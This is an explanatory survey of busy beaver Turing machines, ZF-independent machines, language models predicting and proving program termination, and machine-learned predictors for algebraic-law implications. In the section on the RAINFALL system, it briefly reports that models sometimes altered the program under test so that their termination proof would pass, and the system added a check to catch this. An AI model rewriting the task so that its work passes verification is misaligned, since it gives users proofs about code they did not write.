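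However, the sequence is completely determined, so this is not a proof. A proof would probably require knowing how the powers of 3/2 are distributed between whole numbers, which is a long-standing open question. Blanchard and colleagues also warn that poor probability models can predict that a machine will certainly halt even when it provably runs forever.

The collaboration calls machines like Antihydra *Cryptids*, because their halting depends on a mathematical problem that seems hard. Similar estimates suggest that some Cryptids halt. One six-state machine has an estimated 3/5 chance of running forever, so no one can confidently guess whether it halts.

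### Machines settled with AI

According to BusyBeaverWiki, the list of unsettled six-state machines shrank from 999 to 608 between 31 August and 30 October 2026, after falling by only 327 in the previous eight months. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) credits much of that month's progress to the growing use of AI solvers. A fast month is weak evidence by itself, since the list also lost 901 machines in three weeks of September 2025.

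Machines with two states and five symbols provide clearer evidence. In late September 2026 a contributor called prurq reported settling 21 of the 60 remaining cases with OpenAI's GPT-6 and Aristotle, an AI system that writes formal proofs. By 9 October there were 22 AI-assisted proofs, and on 3 November mxdys confirmed them all in Rocq. Another machine turned out to halt, which left 37 cases.

Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, used AI to look for rules that describe how unsettled machines behave. Their system at Google DeepMind runs a machine and compresses its tape into blocks of repeated symbols. A Gemini model then proposes rules for how the blocks change, tests them on further runs and drafts a proof. An AI agent turns the draft into a proof that Lean can check.

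The system found and proved exact Collatz-like rules for eleven six-state machines that had no published analysis. These rules replace a question about billions of steps with a short arithmetic question, as Racheline's rules did for Antihydra, but they do not settle whether any of the eleven halts. Dos Santos and colleagues provisionally call the eleven machines Cryptids, but their definition is broader than the collaboration's, which also requires the arithmetic question to be recognized as hard. Some of the eleven may therefore turn out to be easy once someone studies their rules.

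### What the five-state labels leave out

A learner could now train on the correct halting label for every Turing machine with up to five states, but it would still learn little about machines with six.

The loop decider alone settles 96.7% of the five-state machines. All but 183 of the machines that halt do so during the runs this decider uses. A learner that answered "runs forever" for every machine still running at that point would be wrong about only one machine in a million, without having learned how to prove that a machine runs forever. Predicting that a machine halts only if it does so within 47,176,870 steps is always correct for machines with up to five states, but it is wrong for the six-state record holder.

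As the number of states grows, the harder machines need different kinds of proof. Loop detection and finite-automaton invariants settle every four-state machine. Blanchard and colleagues suspect that some five-state machines have no suitable invariant that a finite automaton can describe, including the 17 they settled with weighted automata, which can also keep a running total. Some six-state machines lead to open problems in number theory, and none of the methods in the five-state proof settles the six-state machine Antihydra.

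It was hard to predict from the smaller cases where Cryptids would first appear. Blanchard and colleagues call it surprising and lucky that there are none with five states. The threshold is six states only for machines with two symbols. A Cryptid needs only three states with three symbols, and only two states with five symbols.

Turing's theorem does not explain why six-state machines are hard to settle, because it does not apply to a finite set of machines. People may yet settle them all. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody ever will, but they add that they are continuing a tradition of such predictions, which includes an incorrect one by Brady.

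### A machine that set theory cannot settle

For some larger machines, the usual methods of mathematics provably cannot settle whether they halt. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* explains one way to build such a machine by adapting the diagonal argument. The construction starts with a list of axioms that proves only true statements. A machine M goes through every possible proof from those axioms and halts if it finds a proof that M never halts. If M halted, the axioms would have proved something false, so M runs forever and the axioms cannot prove that it does.

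The smallest known examples use a simpler search. Each machine lists the proofs from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms of set theory (ZF), which are enough to derive nearly all of mathematics, and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. It therefore runs forever exactly when ZF is *consistent*, meaning free of contradictions. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that ZF, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency, so ZF cannot prove that the machine runs forever.

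ZF cannot prove the value of the busy beaver number for that many states either. If it could prove that the number was b, it could also prove by calculation that the machine was still running after b steps. It would follow that the machine never halts, which ZF cannot prove.

Yedidia and Aaronson built the first explicit machine of this kind, with 7,910 states, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016). People write the proof search in a small programming language, and a compiler converts it into a Turing machine's table. Improving the compiler or simplifying the axioms can reduce the number of states. For example, Andrew Wade's 432-state machine from August 2025 leaves out one axiom of ZF, because the remaining axioms are consistent exactly when the full list is.

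In October 2026 the record fell four times, to 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. The people who found the 254-state and 230-state machines used ChatGPT, and Claude helped produce computer-checked proofs for the last three machines. On 21 October, Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine, the smallest listed in BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*.

Stronger axioms can settle whether these machines halt. Most mathematicians already believe that ZF is consistent, and adding that statement to ZF makes it easy to prove that the 215-state machine runs forever. But the stronger axioms cannot prove their own consistency, so there is a similar machine that they cannot prove runs forever.

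The smallest number of states for which ZF cannot determine the busy beaver number is at least 6 and at most 215. The lower bound holds because the five-state proof can be carried out in ZF. Aaronson has conjectured that the number is at most 20. Nobody has shown that ZF cannot settle whether Antihydra, or any other six-state machine, halts.

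## Language models that predict whether programs terminate

The halting problem matters in practice to software engineers because an endless loop can freeze a program or use up a machine's resources. They usually want to know whether a program *terminates*, meaning that it halts on every possible input. Specialized tools for trying to prove termination have existed for decades, and *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) compares them with language models.

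Confirming that a program halts on every input is harder than confirming that it halts on one, because no finite number of runs covers infinitely many inputs. Raad, Vanegue and O'Hearn point out in *Non-termination Proving at Scale* (2024) that neither termination nor non-termination is even semi-decidable when memory is unlimited.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that any property depending only on a program's behaviour is undecidable, unless all programs have it or none do. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and on which inputs it runs forever. For example, it is undecidable whether a program prints 0 for every input, or whether it gives the same results as a particular other program. Whether a program has fewer than 100 lines is decidable, because that depends on its text.

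The proof is a reduction from halting. Suppose a checker could decide whether a program prints 0 for every input. To find out whether a program P halts on an input x, write a new program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x and then prints 0. If P halts on x, Q prints 0 for every input. If P runs forever, Q never prints anything. The checker's answer about Q would therefore settle whether P halts on x, which no algorithm can do in general. For other properties, Q ends by imitating a program that has the property. (If a program that always runs forever has the property too, the same argument works for the opposite property.)

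So replacing halting with a more modest question about a program's behaviour doesn't help. But Rice's theorem, like Turing's, allows a tool that sometimes returns "unknown" and is otherwise always right.

Both theorems also assume unlimited memory. A program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so it can run forever only by returning to an earlier state. This makes termination decidable in principle for many real programs, but ten 32-bit variables already have 2³²⁰ combinations of values.

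### Proving that a loop stops or runs forever

A *ranking function* proves that a loop stops. It assigns each program state (the current values of the variables) an integer that is at least 0 whenever an iteration begins and decreases with every iteration. An integer cannot decrease forever without going below 0, so the loop must end.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, use this loop as an example, where x and y can start as any whole numbers:

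- While x > 0, subtract y from x, then add 1 to y.

If y starts out negative, x grows at first, so x itself is not a ranking function. Li and colleagues show that no formula of the form ax + by + c is one either. Each round lowers the formula's value by ay − b. Unless a is 0, this amount is zero or negative for some values of y, so the formula does not always decrease. If a is 0, the formula depends only on y, and a large enough x keeps the loop running after the formula's value has fallen below 0.

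A quadratic formula does work. *Feedback & Synthesis in LLM-Assisted Termination Proofs* (Medley and Manolios, 2026) gives one for a mirror image of this loop. For this loop, the formula becomes (y − 1)² + 2x. One round changes it to y² + 2(x − y), which is 1 less. Starting from x = 3 and y = −2, the loop runs as follows.

| Rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
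| x | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| y | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| (y − 1)² + 2x | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Every terminating program without random choices has a ranking function, because the number of rounds remaining is itself a ranking function. But it is hard to find a checkable formula for one.

A *recurrent set* proves that a loop can run forever. It is a set of states that the program can enter, in which the loop always continues, and from which each round leads back into the set. The invariants for Turing machines in the five-state proof worked in the same way. One of the programs that Sultan and colleagues discuss contains this loop:

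- While y > 0, set y to −x − 1 if x is negative, and otherwise subtract 1 from y.

The states with x < −1 and y > 0 form a recurrent set. The loop never changes x, and −x − 1 is at least 1, so y stays positive. If x is −1, y becomes 0 and the loop stops. If x is 0 or more, y counts down to 0.

Nobody has found either kind of proof for the Collatz loop, which halves x if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1, until x is 1. The Collatz conjecture says that this loop terminates for every positive starting number. A ranking function for all those numbers would prove the conjecture, and a recurrent set would refute it. ProofAtlas, a site for AI-assisted mathematics, lists the conjecture as open. It also presents a September 2026 manuscript by Lech Mazur, with a proof checked in Lean, showing that a positive fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln(n) steps.

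### Language models against verification tools

SV-COMP is an annual competition for software verification tools. The 2025 edition evaluated 62 of them (Beyer and Strejček, *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*, 2025). Sultan and colleagues gave language models the competition's 2,328 termination problems, which are all C programs. Of these programs, 65.6% terminate. They average about 6,000 tokens (word fragments), and the longest has nearly 97,000.

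For each program, a model answered "terminates", "does not terminate" or "unknown". If it answered "does not terminate", it also had to supply a *witness*, a graph of program steps containing a cycle that the program can follow forever. The verification tool UAutomizer then checked the witness. A model that answered "terminates" did not have to prove it. *Transition Invariants Revisited* (Beyer, Jankola and Lingsch-Rosenfeld, 2026) notes that the standard witness formats could not express a proof of termination, and proposes a way to do so.

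The competition's scoring punishes wrong answers heavily, especially a failure to notice an endless loop.

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| "Terminates", correct | +2 |
| "Does not terminate", correct with a valid witness | +1 |
| "Does not terminate", correct with an invalid witness | 0 |
| "Unknown" | 0 |
| "Does not terminate", wrong | −16 |
| "Terminates", wrong | −32 |

Under these rules, answering "terminates" gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 94%. A model that answered "terminates" for every program would be right about two-thirds of the time but would lose more than 22,000 points, before the competition adjusts scores for category size.

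Sultan and colleagues therefore also scored the models with a voting rule. They collected 20 answers per program, drew ten at random and ignored any "unknown" among them. If the remaining answers all agreed, that was the model's answer. Any disagreement counted as "unknown".

The table also gives F1 scores for single answers. For a given verdict, the F1 score combines how often the model is right when it gives that verdict with the share of programs fitting that verdict that it finds. A perfect score is 1, and "unknown" counts as a mistake.

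| System | Score, one answer | Score, ten votes | F1, terminating | F1, non-terminating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 0.73 | 0.49 |

The top three tools in the 2025 competition were PROTON with 3,685 points, UAutomizer with 3,334 and AProVE with 2,219, out of 4,079. With voting, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come second and third. GPT-4o, the only model in the test that does not reason at length before answering, did much worse. Its F1 score for terminating programs was lower than the 0.79 that a model would get by always answering "terminates", partly because it often answered "unknown".

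Voting helped the weaker models most, mainly by turning risky answers into "unknown". Qwen3-32B gave conflicting answers on 23% of the programs, compared with 3% for GPT-5. Treating Qwen3-32B's conflicting answers as "unknown" added 2,670 points to its score but lowered its F1 for non-terminating programs from 0.78 to 0.59.

The ranking is only a rough comparison because nobody entered the models in the competition. The tools had to finish within 15 minutes of processor time, while the models gave ten answers per program on different hardware. Medley and Manolios suspect that an official entry would have had trouble with the time and hardware limits. On the other hand, the competition accepts a witness if any of several validators confirms it, and Sultan and colleagues used only one.

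### Correct verdicts with invalid witnesses

When GPT-5 correctly answered that a program does not terminate, its witness graph was valid only 41.4% of the time. The rate was 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 25% and 31% for the other models. Formatting errors explain few of these failures. GPT-5 made none, but the validator still rejected most of its graphs.

Models probably find it harder to give a valid witness for longer programs. Among the non-terminating programs that GPT-5 identified, those for which it gave a valid witness averaged about 4,900 tokens, and the rest averaged about 10,400. On 40 short programs with at most two inputs, Claude's first witness was correct 80% of the time.

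The team also asked for a simpler kind of evidence for the same 40 programs, a formula that describes exactly which inputs make the program run forever. For the loop with −x − 1 above, the correct formula is "x < −1 and y > 0". The formula "x < 0 and y > 0" would count as wrong because the loop stops when x is −1. Claude's first formula was correct 87% of the time on these programs and 77% of the time on another 40 whose conditions involve products or squares.

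On short programs, the models can often detect an endless loop and identify its cause. The results for long programs are harder to interpret, because a model may identify a loop that looks endless without working out how the program reaches it, or it may analyze the loop correctly and make a mistake somewhere in a long graph.

Every model's score fell as programs got longer. The programs that GPT-5 wrongly called terminating averaged about 13,500 tokens, compared with 4,400 for those it correctly called terminating. Length may not be the cause, since longer programs also tend to be more complicated. GPT-5 failed on 15% of the main group of multi-threaded programs, in which several processes run at once, but on 1.3% of the group called "product-lines". The product-lines group makes up about a quarter of the benchmark and consists of variants of the same software, so the benchmark's 2,328 programs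 provide fewer than 2,328 independent tests.

The models may also have seen the programs and their labels in training, because both are public. Sultan and colleagues think memorization is unlikely to explain the results. Their evidence includes the models' success with the new formula format and a test on a different benchmark, in which renaming functions and variables did not lower accuracy. They also cite the decline in performance on longer programs, but this is weaker evidence because long programs are probably harder to memorize too.

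### Letting a checker decide

A model can propose many invalid proofs without doing harm if a checker rejects them. In *Leveraging LLMs for Program Verification*, Kamath, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) had language models propose ranking functions in this way, and several systems extended the method in 2026.

LIFT, the system in *LLM-Guided Loop Bound Generation for Program Termination Verification*, prompts a language model for an upper limit on how many times a loop can run. A limit can be higher than necessary and still prove termination, so it is often easier to find than an exact argument. If the checker rejects the limit, LIFT sends the model an explanation of what went wrong and prompts it again. LIFT proved termination for 152 of 171 public test programs.

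Li and colleagues ask for a ranking function instead. Their system, RAINFALL, inserts four blanks into the program, and the model fills them with code that computes the ranking function and states the conditions it must meet. The system then checks three things:

1. The model has not changed the original program.
2. The stated conditions are enough to prove termination.
3. The conditions hold in every possible run.

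The first check is necessary because models sometimes prove something about a different program. In the example loop, a model replaced "subtract y from x" with "subtract 1 from x" and then gave x as the ranking function. The proof is valid only for the altered loop. After a rejection, the model gets an explanation and up to five more attempts.

With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, RAINFALL proved termination for 333 of 358 programs. PROTON 2.1, which won the termination category of the 2026 competition, proved 311, and the two together proved 346. RAINFALL's result is impressive only because the system had to supply proofs. All 358 programs terminate, so answering "terminates" every time would have been correct.

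Medley and Manolios tested whether models can prove termination for functions they have not seen before. They started with 42 functions from a university course and past competitions. The open model gpt-oss-120b, working with the proof assistant ACL2s, solved 93% of the competition problems and 70% of the course problems. ACL2s's own termination analysis solved 63% and 65%, respectively.

In one problem, a loop triples a and doubles b while 0 < a < b. Both numbers grow, but b/a shrinks by a third each time. In two of 20 attempts, the model found the ranking function 3b/a, rounded down. This function works because each pass through the loop reduces 3b/a by b/a, which is more than 1, so the rounded value must fall too.

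The researchers then made new problems by joining two functions, with a switch that selects which one runs. If each function has a ranking function, the sum of the two is a ranking function for the combination, because one part falls while the other stays the same. The model often failed on these combinations even when it could solve both parts separately. Explaining how the problems were made and how to split them up did not greatly improve its results on ten hard cases. But when ACL2s split each problem into single loops and the model only supplied a ranking function for each, together they solved 39% more problems than the model alone.

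This is good evidence that the model had not learned a general method for constructing termination proofs, at least not one it could apply reliably. Stronger models may not have the same weakness.

### Small networks trained to estimate termination

A small network can also learn from labelled programs to estimate whether a program terminates, without giving a proof. The main difficulty is that collections of programs contain very few non-terminating examples, so a network can score well by always predicting termination.

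In *Transformers for Program Termination*, Alon and David (2026) trained several small transformers to predict whether programs terminate. To keep the networks from neglecting the rarer outcome, they showed them more examples of it and trained each network with a different objective that gave errors on those examples more weight. Combining the networks' predictions worked much better than using any single network, and also outperformed the large general-purpose language models they tested. The predictions could help engineers decide which programs to examine first, but they are not proofs and cannot rule out an endless loop.

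Proofs of non-termination are scarce, so researchers sometimes run a program for a limited time instead. *CWM* (2025), the paper that introduced Meta's model of that name, tested the model on 115 terminating and 115 non-terminating Python programs, and used a timeout as a stand-in for running forever when judging its claims of non-termination. Anyone can check whether a program is still running at the time limit, but this test also counts slow programs that eventually stop as non-terminating.

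### Which programs have labels

A program can enter a benchmark like SV-COMP's only if somebody knows whether it terminates. This rules out the Collatz loop with unlimited whole numbers and Antihydra, a six-state Turing machine, because nobody knows whether either terminates. High accuracy on such a benchmark therefore shows agreement with known answers. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that existing methods can already prove nearly everything in these collections. On one set of 170 programs, RAINFALL could prove at least 167 by using two models and allowing the checker ten minutes per attempt, and PROTON could prove the other three.

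One reply is that real software seldom contains such loops. Programmers usually have a reason for expecting a loop to stop, such as a counter that reaches a limit or a list that runs out, and a ranking function expresses that reason. Sultan and colleagues similarly argue that SV-COMP resembles naturally occurring problems more than a collection designed to be difficult, because it grew from many people's contributions.

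This reply is convincing for loops whose termination depends on open problems in number theory, but less so for large programs, which may lack labels only because no tool can handle their size, simultaneous processes or complicated use of memory. Competition programs are mostly small and self-contained, and the models made more mistakes on long and multi-threaded ones. The models could therefore be less accurate on ordinary commercial software than on the labelled programs, even if none of that software involves a hard mathematical problem.

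Endless loops are also probably much rarer in working software than in the benchmark, where about a third of the programs have one. Suppose a model detects 97% of non-terminating programs and wrongly flags 1% of terminating ones. On the benchmark, about 98% of its warnings would be correct. If only one program in 1,000 failed to terminate, fewer than 9% would be correct. Engineers could use valid witnesses to separate the real warnings from the false ones, so the low rate of valid witnesses is a practical problem.

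With checkable proofs, researchers can also test models on programs without labels. In a preliminary experiment by Medley and Manolios, GPT-5 produced a witness of non-termination for a problem that no entrant in the 2025 Termination Competition had solved.

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are now more than a year old, and GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5 seem to have no published scores on the full set of SV-COMP termination problems. Li and colleagues tested somewhat newer models on their set of 170 terminating programs. GPT-5.5 proved termination for 163, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash for 161 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 160. With so few programs left, that set can no longer distinguish well between strong models, and the unsettled Turing machines are a harder test.

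## Twenty-two million implications between algebraic laws

Collections of labelled programs leave out the programs that nobody has settled. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the mathematician Terence Tao and more than fifty collaborators avoided this problem in algebra. In work that began in September 2024, they fixed a list of about 22 million questions about whether one algebraic law implies another, and answered all of them.

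### Laws and implications

A *magma* is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements x and y, in that order, into an element x ◇ y of the set. The operation need not follow any other rule, so any completed multiplication table defines a finite magma. An *equational law* is an equation between expressions built from variables and ◇, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x. A magma satisfies a law if the equation holds whichever elements replace the variables. Law A *implies* law B if every magma that satisfies A also satisfies B.

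Neither the commutative law nor the associative law, (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z), implies the other. Janota, Rawson and Schulz (2026) point out in *Case Study* that averaging two numbers is commutative but not associative, while multiplying matrices is associative but not commutative.

To prove a true implication, one substitutes expressions for variables. For example, the law x ◇ x = y ◇ z implies the commutative law. Substituting p for y and q for z gives x ◇ x = p ◇ q, and swapping p and q gives x ◇ x = q ◇ p. Therefore p ◇ q = q ◇ p for any p and q.

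A single counterexample refutes an implication. Tao gives this sample problem in *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* (2026), on his blog What's new: if x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (z ◇ w) ◇ w always holds, must x ◇ (y ◇ x) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z hold too? The following magma shows that the answer is no. The row gives the first element and the column the second.

| ◇ | 0 | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
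| **a** | 0 | 0 | c | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **c** | 0 | d | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **d** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both sides of the first law always equal 0. On the left, y ◇ z is 0, c or d, and those three columns contain only 0s. On the right, (z ◇ w) ◇ w could differ from 0 only if z ◇ w were c, because a never appears in the table, but z ◇ w is c only when w is b, and c ◇ b = 0. The second law fails when x = z = a and y = b, since its left side is 0 and its right side is c ◇ a = d. No magma with fewer than five elements refutes this implication.

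### Why searching for proofs and counterexamples is not enough

By Garrett Birkhoff's completeness theorem, law A implies law B exactly when a finite chain of substitutions using A turns the left side of B into the right side. An algorithm that tries every chain will eventually confirm any true implication, so implication is semi-decidable. Bolan and colleagues note that it is also undecidable.

A second algorithm could search every finite multiplication table for a counterexample. If every false implication had a finite counterexample, running the two searches side by side would decide every case. Since no decision procedure exists, some false implications must have only infinite counterexamples. Even among the short laws in the project, more than 800 false implications hold in every finite magma.

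### Answering every question on the list

The list contains the 4,694 laws that use ◇ at most four times, treating laws as the same if they differ only in variable names or in which side comes first. This gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 ordered pairs of different laws. If we also count each law paired with itself, 8,178,279 implications (37.12%) are true and 13,855,357 (62.88%) are false.

Most answers follow from others. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and swapping the two inputs of every ◇ in both laws does not change whether one implies the other. The collaborators therefore needed direct proofs for only 10,657 of the true implications (0.13%). They wrote a very small number by hand and found the rest with simple rewriting rules and automated theorem provers. In a rough count on the project's forum, Majdoddin (2025, *how many explicitly true relations were proved automatically*)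 credits the tool MagmaEgg with 5,574 of these proofs and the prover Vampire with about 1,775.

Refuting the false implications required more varied methods. One small table can refute thousands of implications, because it satisfies some laws and violates others. Linear rules such as x ◇ y = ax + by supplied many more counterexamples. By 16 October 2024, 362 pairs remained open, less than 0.002% of the total.

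Many of the remaining cases needed an infinite magma. A *greedy construction* starts with a partly filled infinite table that already violates B, then fills in entries one at a time under rules that prevent any violation of A. About two dozen implications required specially designed constructions. The hardest task was proving that x = (y ◇ y) ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y) does not imply x = x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ x)). It took several months, and the Lean proof has just over 4,000 lines.

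The collaborators completed the list on 14 April 2025. Lean checks the 10,657 direct proofs and 586,925 refutations, and separate programs derive the other answers from these. The computer checks mattered because many of the informal proofs contained real errors.

### The case still open for finite magmas

The project also determined which implications hold in all finite magmas, except for one implication and its mirror image. It left open whether every finite magma that satisfies x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) also satisfies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x. A greedy construction produces an infinite magma that satisfies the first law but not the second.

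In a finite magma, we can also cancel y on the left, meaning that y ◇ p = y ◇ q implies p = q. By the first law, every x equals y ◇ z for some z, so the map from z to y ◇ z reaches every element. On a finite set, such a map cannot send two elements to the same place.

Tao (2024), in *FINITE*, a thread on the project's forum, uses this to simplify the problem. Suppose that, for a given x, some y satisfies y ◇ x = x. The first law then becomes x = y ◇ (x ◇ (x ◇ y)). Since x also equals y ◇ x, cancelling y gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ y). Replacing y with x in the first law gives x = x ◇ (x ◇ ((x ◇ x) ◇ x)). Equating these two expressions for x and cancelling x twice gives y = (x ◇ x) ◇ x. Substituting this into y ◇ x = x gives the second law for that x. A counterexample therefore needs an x for which no y satisfies y ◇ x = x.

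Nobody had found such a magma or ruled one out by March 2026, when *Implication semilattice of 990 quadratic quasigroup equational laws* listed the problem as undetermined. Bolan and colleagues tentatively conjecture that a finite counterexample exists.

### A small network with 99.7% accuracy

In October 2024 two participants trained a convolutional network on the nearly finished list, as first reported in *Machine learning, first results* (Brox, 2024). The network received two laws as strings of characters and predicted whether the first implied the second, but gave no proof. The final version had five convolutional layers. Bolan and colleagues report its accuracy on random pairs that were not used in training. The middle column below shows the average number of training pairs with a given law as the *premise* (the A in "A implies B").

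| Share of pairs used for training | Training pairs per premise | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2,816 | 99.7% |
| 5% | 235 | 99.6% |
| 1% | 47 | 99.3% |
| 0.5% | 23 | 98.9% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 92.2% |

When the team replaced the answers with random ones, accuracy fell to 49.99%, so the network had found real patterns. Bolan and colleagues also doubt that it was only chaining known implications, because the smaller training sets contain far fewer than the roughly 600,000 answers needed to derive the rest.

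Of the 4,694 laws, 1,496 are equivalent to x = y, which holds only when all elements are the same. Each of these implies every law on the list, which gives 1,496 × 4,694 = 7,022,224 true implications, or 86% of all the true ones. A program with the simple rule of answering "yes" exactly when the premise is one of these 1,496 laws would be right 94.8% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always answering "no".

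Five labels per premise are usually enough to tell whether it belongs to the group, since laws outside it imply fewer than 8% of the list on average. A program that stored only whether each premise's training labels were mostly "yes" should score roughly 94% with the smallest training set, better than the network did.

Many of these laws can also be recognized from how they are written. In x = (y ◇ z) ◇ y, the right side does not contain x, so every choice of x equals the same value and all elements must be equal. There are 816 laws of this form. Answering "yes" when the premise is one of these laws and "no" otherwise gives 80% accuracy.

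The network learned more than this. It was wrong on about 66,000 pairs in the whole list. Even if all of them had premises not equivalent to x = y, its accuracy on pairs with such premises would be about 99.6%, compared with 92.3% for always answering "no". It is unclear what else it learned, but Tao suspected that it was largely reacting to the number of variables, since a law with few variables seldom implies one with more.

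Random pairs are also a weak test because nearly every law in them also appears in the network's training pairs. Another participant, Adam Topaz, therefore trained a small transformer only on pairs drawn from three-quarters of the laws. It was about 97% accurate whether one or both laws in a pair were unfamiliar. So its predictions depended on the content of the laws, not just on having memorized which ones had many consequences. But 97% is only slightly above the 94.8% that comes from recognizing one group of premises.

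### Errors on the hard pairs

There seems to be no published breakdown of the convolutional network's errors by difficulty, and its overall accuracy is almost no guide to its performance on the hardest pairs. The team trained and tested it without the 362 pairs that were still open, and getting all of those wrong would have lowered its score by less than 0.002 percentage points. An early version of Topaz's transformer predicted "no" for every open pair in its data. This was a sensible guess, but it does not show that the model could distinguish hard true implications from hard false ones.

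A human-readable predictor gives some evidence about hard pairs. In *An implication predictor*, Tao (2026) produced a short Python program using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. The program tests pairs of laws on small magmas and linear rules, and looks for easy substitutions. It is about 98% accurate on random pairs, but of eight hard examples that Tao lists, it gets three wrong, each time rating a false implication as probably true.

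The program gives one of the three, the sample problem from Tao's blog, a 63% chance of being true. The smallest counterexample has five elements, and no linear rule provides one, which probably explains the mistake. Eight examples are too few to estimate an error rate, but one would expect these errors from a program that leans towards "yes" once it has tried all its counterexamples.

### Cheat sheets for language models

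In March 2026 Tao and Damek Davis launched a competition, hosted by the SAIR Foundation, to compress the project's results into a *cheat sheet*, a text of at most 10 kilobytes that helps a cheap language model answer these questions. Tao wrote in the announcement that such models were right only about 50% of the time without help, and 55% to 60% with a suitable prompt.

Cázares (2026), one of the contestants, tested more than 40 cheat sheets in *Less Is More*. The table shows results for the model gpt-oss-120b on 400 hard problems, about half of which are true implications.

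| Cheat sheet | All problems | True implications | False implications |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.75% | 82.6% | 38.0% |
| Small tables first | 71.8% | 78.5% | 65.4% |
| Check for laws equivalent to x = y first | 79.25% | 95.9% | 63.4% |

Without a cheat sheet, the model answered "yes" too often. Both cheat sheets included multiplication tables with two or three elements, which helped it reject false implications, but tables that small cannot refute Tao's sample problem.

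The improvement did not carry over reliably to the competition's official test, where the cheat sheet that had scored 79.25% did worse than no cheat sheet, while the simpler one still helped. This suggests that some of the gain came from fitting the instructions to one set of problems. Longer instructions were not generally better. The longest, at 4,878 bytes, scored 54% on a sample of 50 problems. Cázares concludes that a prompt can help a model apply mathematics it has already learned but cannot teach it new mathematics.

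In the second stage, contestants had to give a certificate with every answer, either a proof or a counterexample that Lean could check (SAIR Foundation, *Mathematics Distillation Challenge*). *A Certificate-Producing Cascade for Equational Implication* (Ma, Zhang and Cázares, 2026) describes a conventional search program that alternates between looking for counterexamples and looking for proofs. It produced valid certificates for all 1,889 public problems without using a language model. The team had developed the program on public problems, so this result does not show how it would do on the hidden ones. Unlike the predictors, the program never treats a failure to find a counterexample as evidence that an implication is true.

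### Testing predictors on longer laws

There are 57,882 laws with exactly five uses of ◇. Bolan and colleagues suggest that their network might predict implications between these laws and so help theorem provers decide whether to look first for a proof or a counterexample. Tao has not tested the evolved program on laws this long.

A sharp fall in accuracy on longer laws would show that a predictor had relied on features specific to short ones. High accuracy would be harder to interpret, because some surface features remain useful at every length. For example, about 15% of the five-operation laws have a single variable alone on one side that does not appear on the other, and each of these laws implies every law.

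A better test would exclude premises equivalent to x = y and pair each remaining premise with equal numbers of true and false conclusions, matched for length and number of variables. Researchers could then measure how accuracy varies with the length of the shortest known proof or the size of the smallest known counterexample. A predictor that had learned something close to implication should keep most of its accuracy when the way the laws are written no longer helps.

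Some checks on a predictor do not require knowing the correct answers. Its prediction should stay the same if the variables are renamed or the two sides of every ◇ are swapped in both laws. If it accepts that A implies B and that B implies C but denies that A implies C, at least one of its answers is wrong. Like Fluri and colleagues' checks on chess engines, these checks can expose mistakes but cannot show that the answers are right.

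Exact labels become harder to get as laws grow longer. Because implication is undecidable, no computable function of the laws' length bounds how long a proof may need to be. The five-operation law x = y ◇ (y ◇ (y ◇ (x ◇ (z ◇ y)))) implies x = y in every finite magma. But in December 2025 Bolan and colleagues still listed as open whether any infinite magma satisfies the law, so nobody could yet label the implication true or false for magmas in general.

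## Conjectures that hold in every small case

No algorithm can always decide whether one algebraic law implies another, but a long enough search confirms every implication that holds. Truth about the whole numbers is not even semi-decidable, meaning that no search procedure can confirm every true statement about them and only the true ones. Mathematicians often form conjectures about numbers by checking small cases, and some conjectures that held in every case checked turned out to be false.

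### True, provable and proved

A sentence of arithmetic is *true* if it is correct about the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. It is *provable* from a list of axioms if some finite chain of logical steps leads from the axioms to it, whether or not anyone has written the chain down. It is *proved* once somebody has written it down. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about prime numbers, was always true and always provable from the axioms mathematicians use today, but nobody proved it until November 2026.

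Provability is semi-decidable, because a program can list every candidate proof and check each one. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that provability has no decision procedure. Turing translated any program P and input x into a sentence that is provable exactly when P halts on x, so a decision procedure for provability would also decide halting.

Arithmetic can describe programs because of a method Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which codes any finite list as numbers and decodes it using only addition and multiplication. "P halts on x" then becomes "there is a number that codes a run of P on x ending in a halt".

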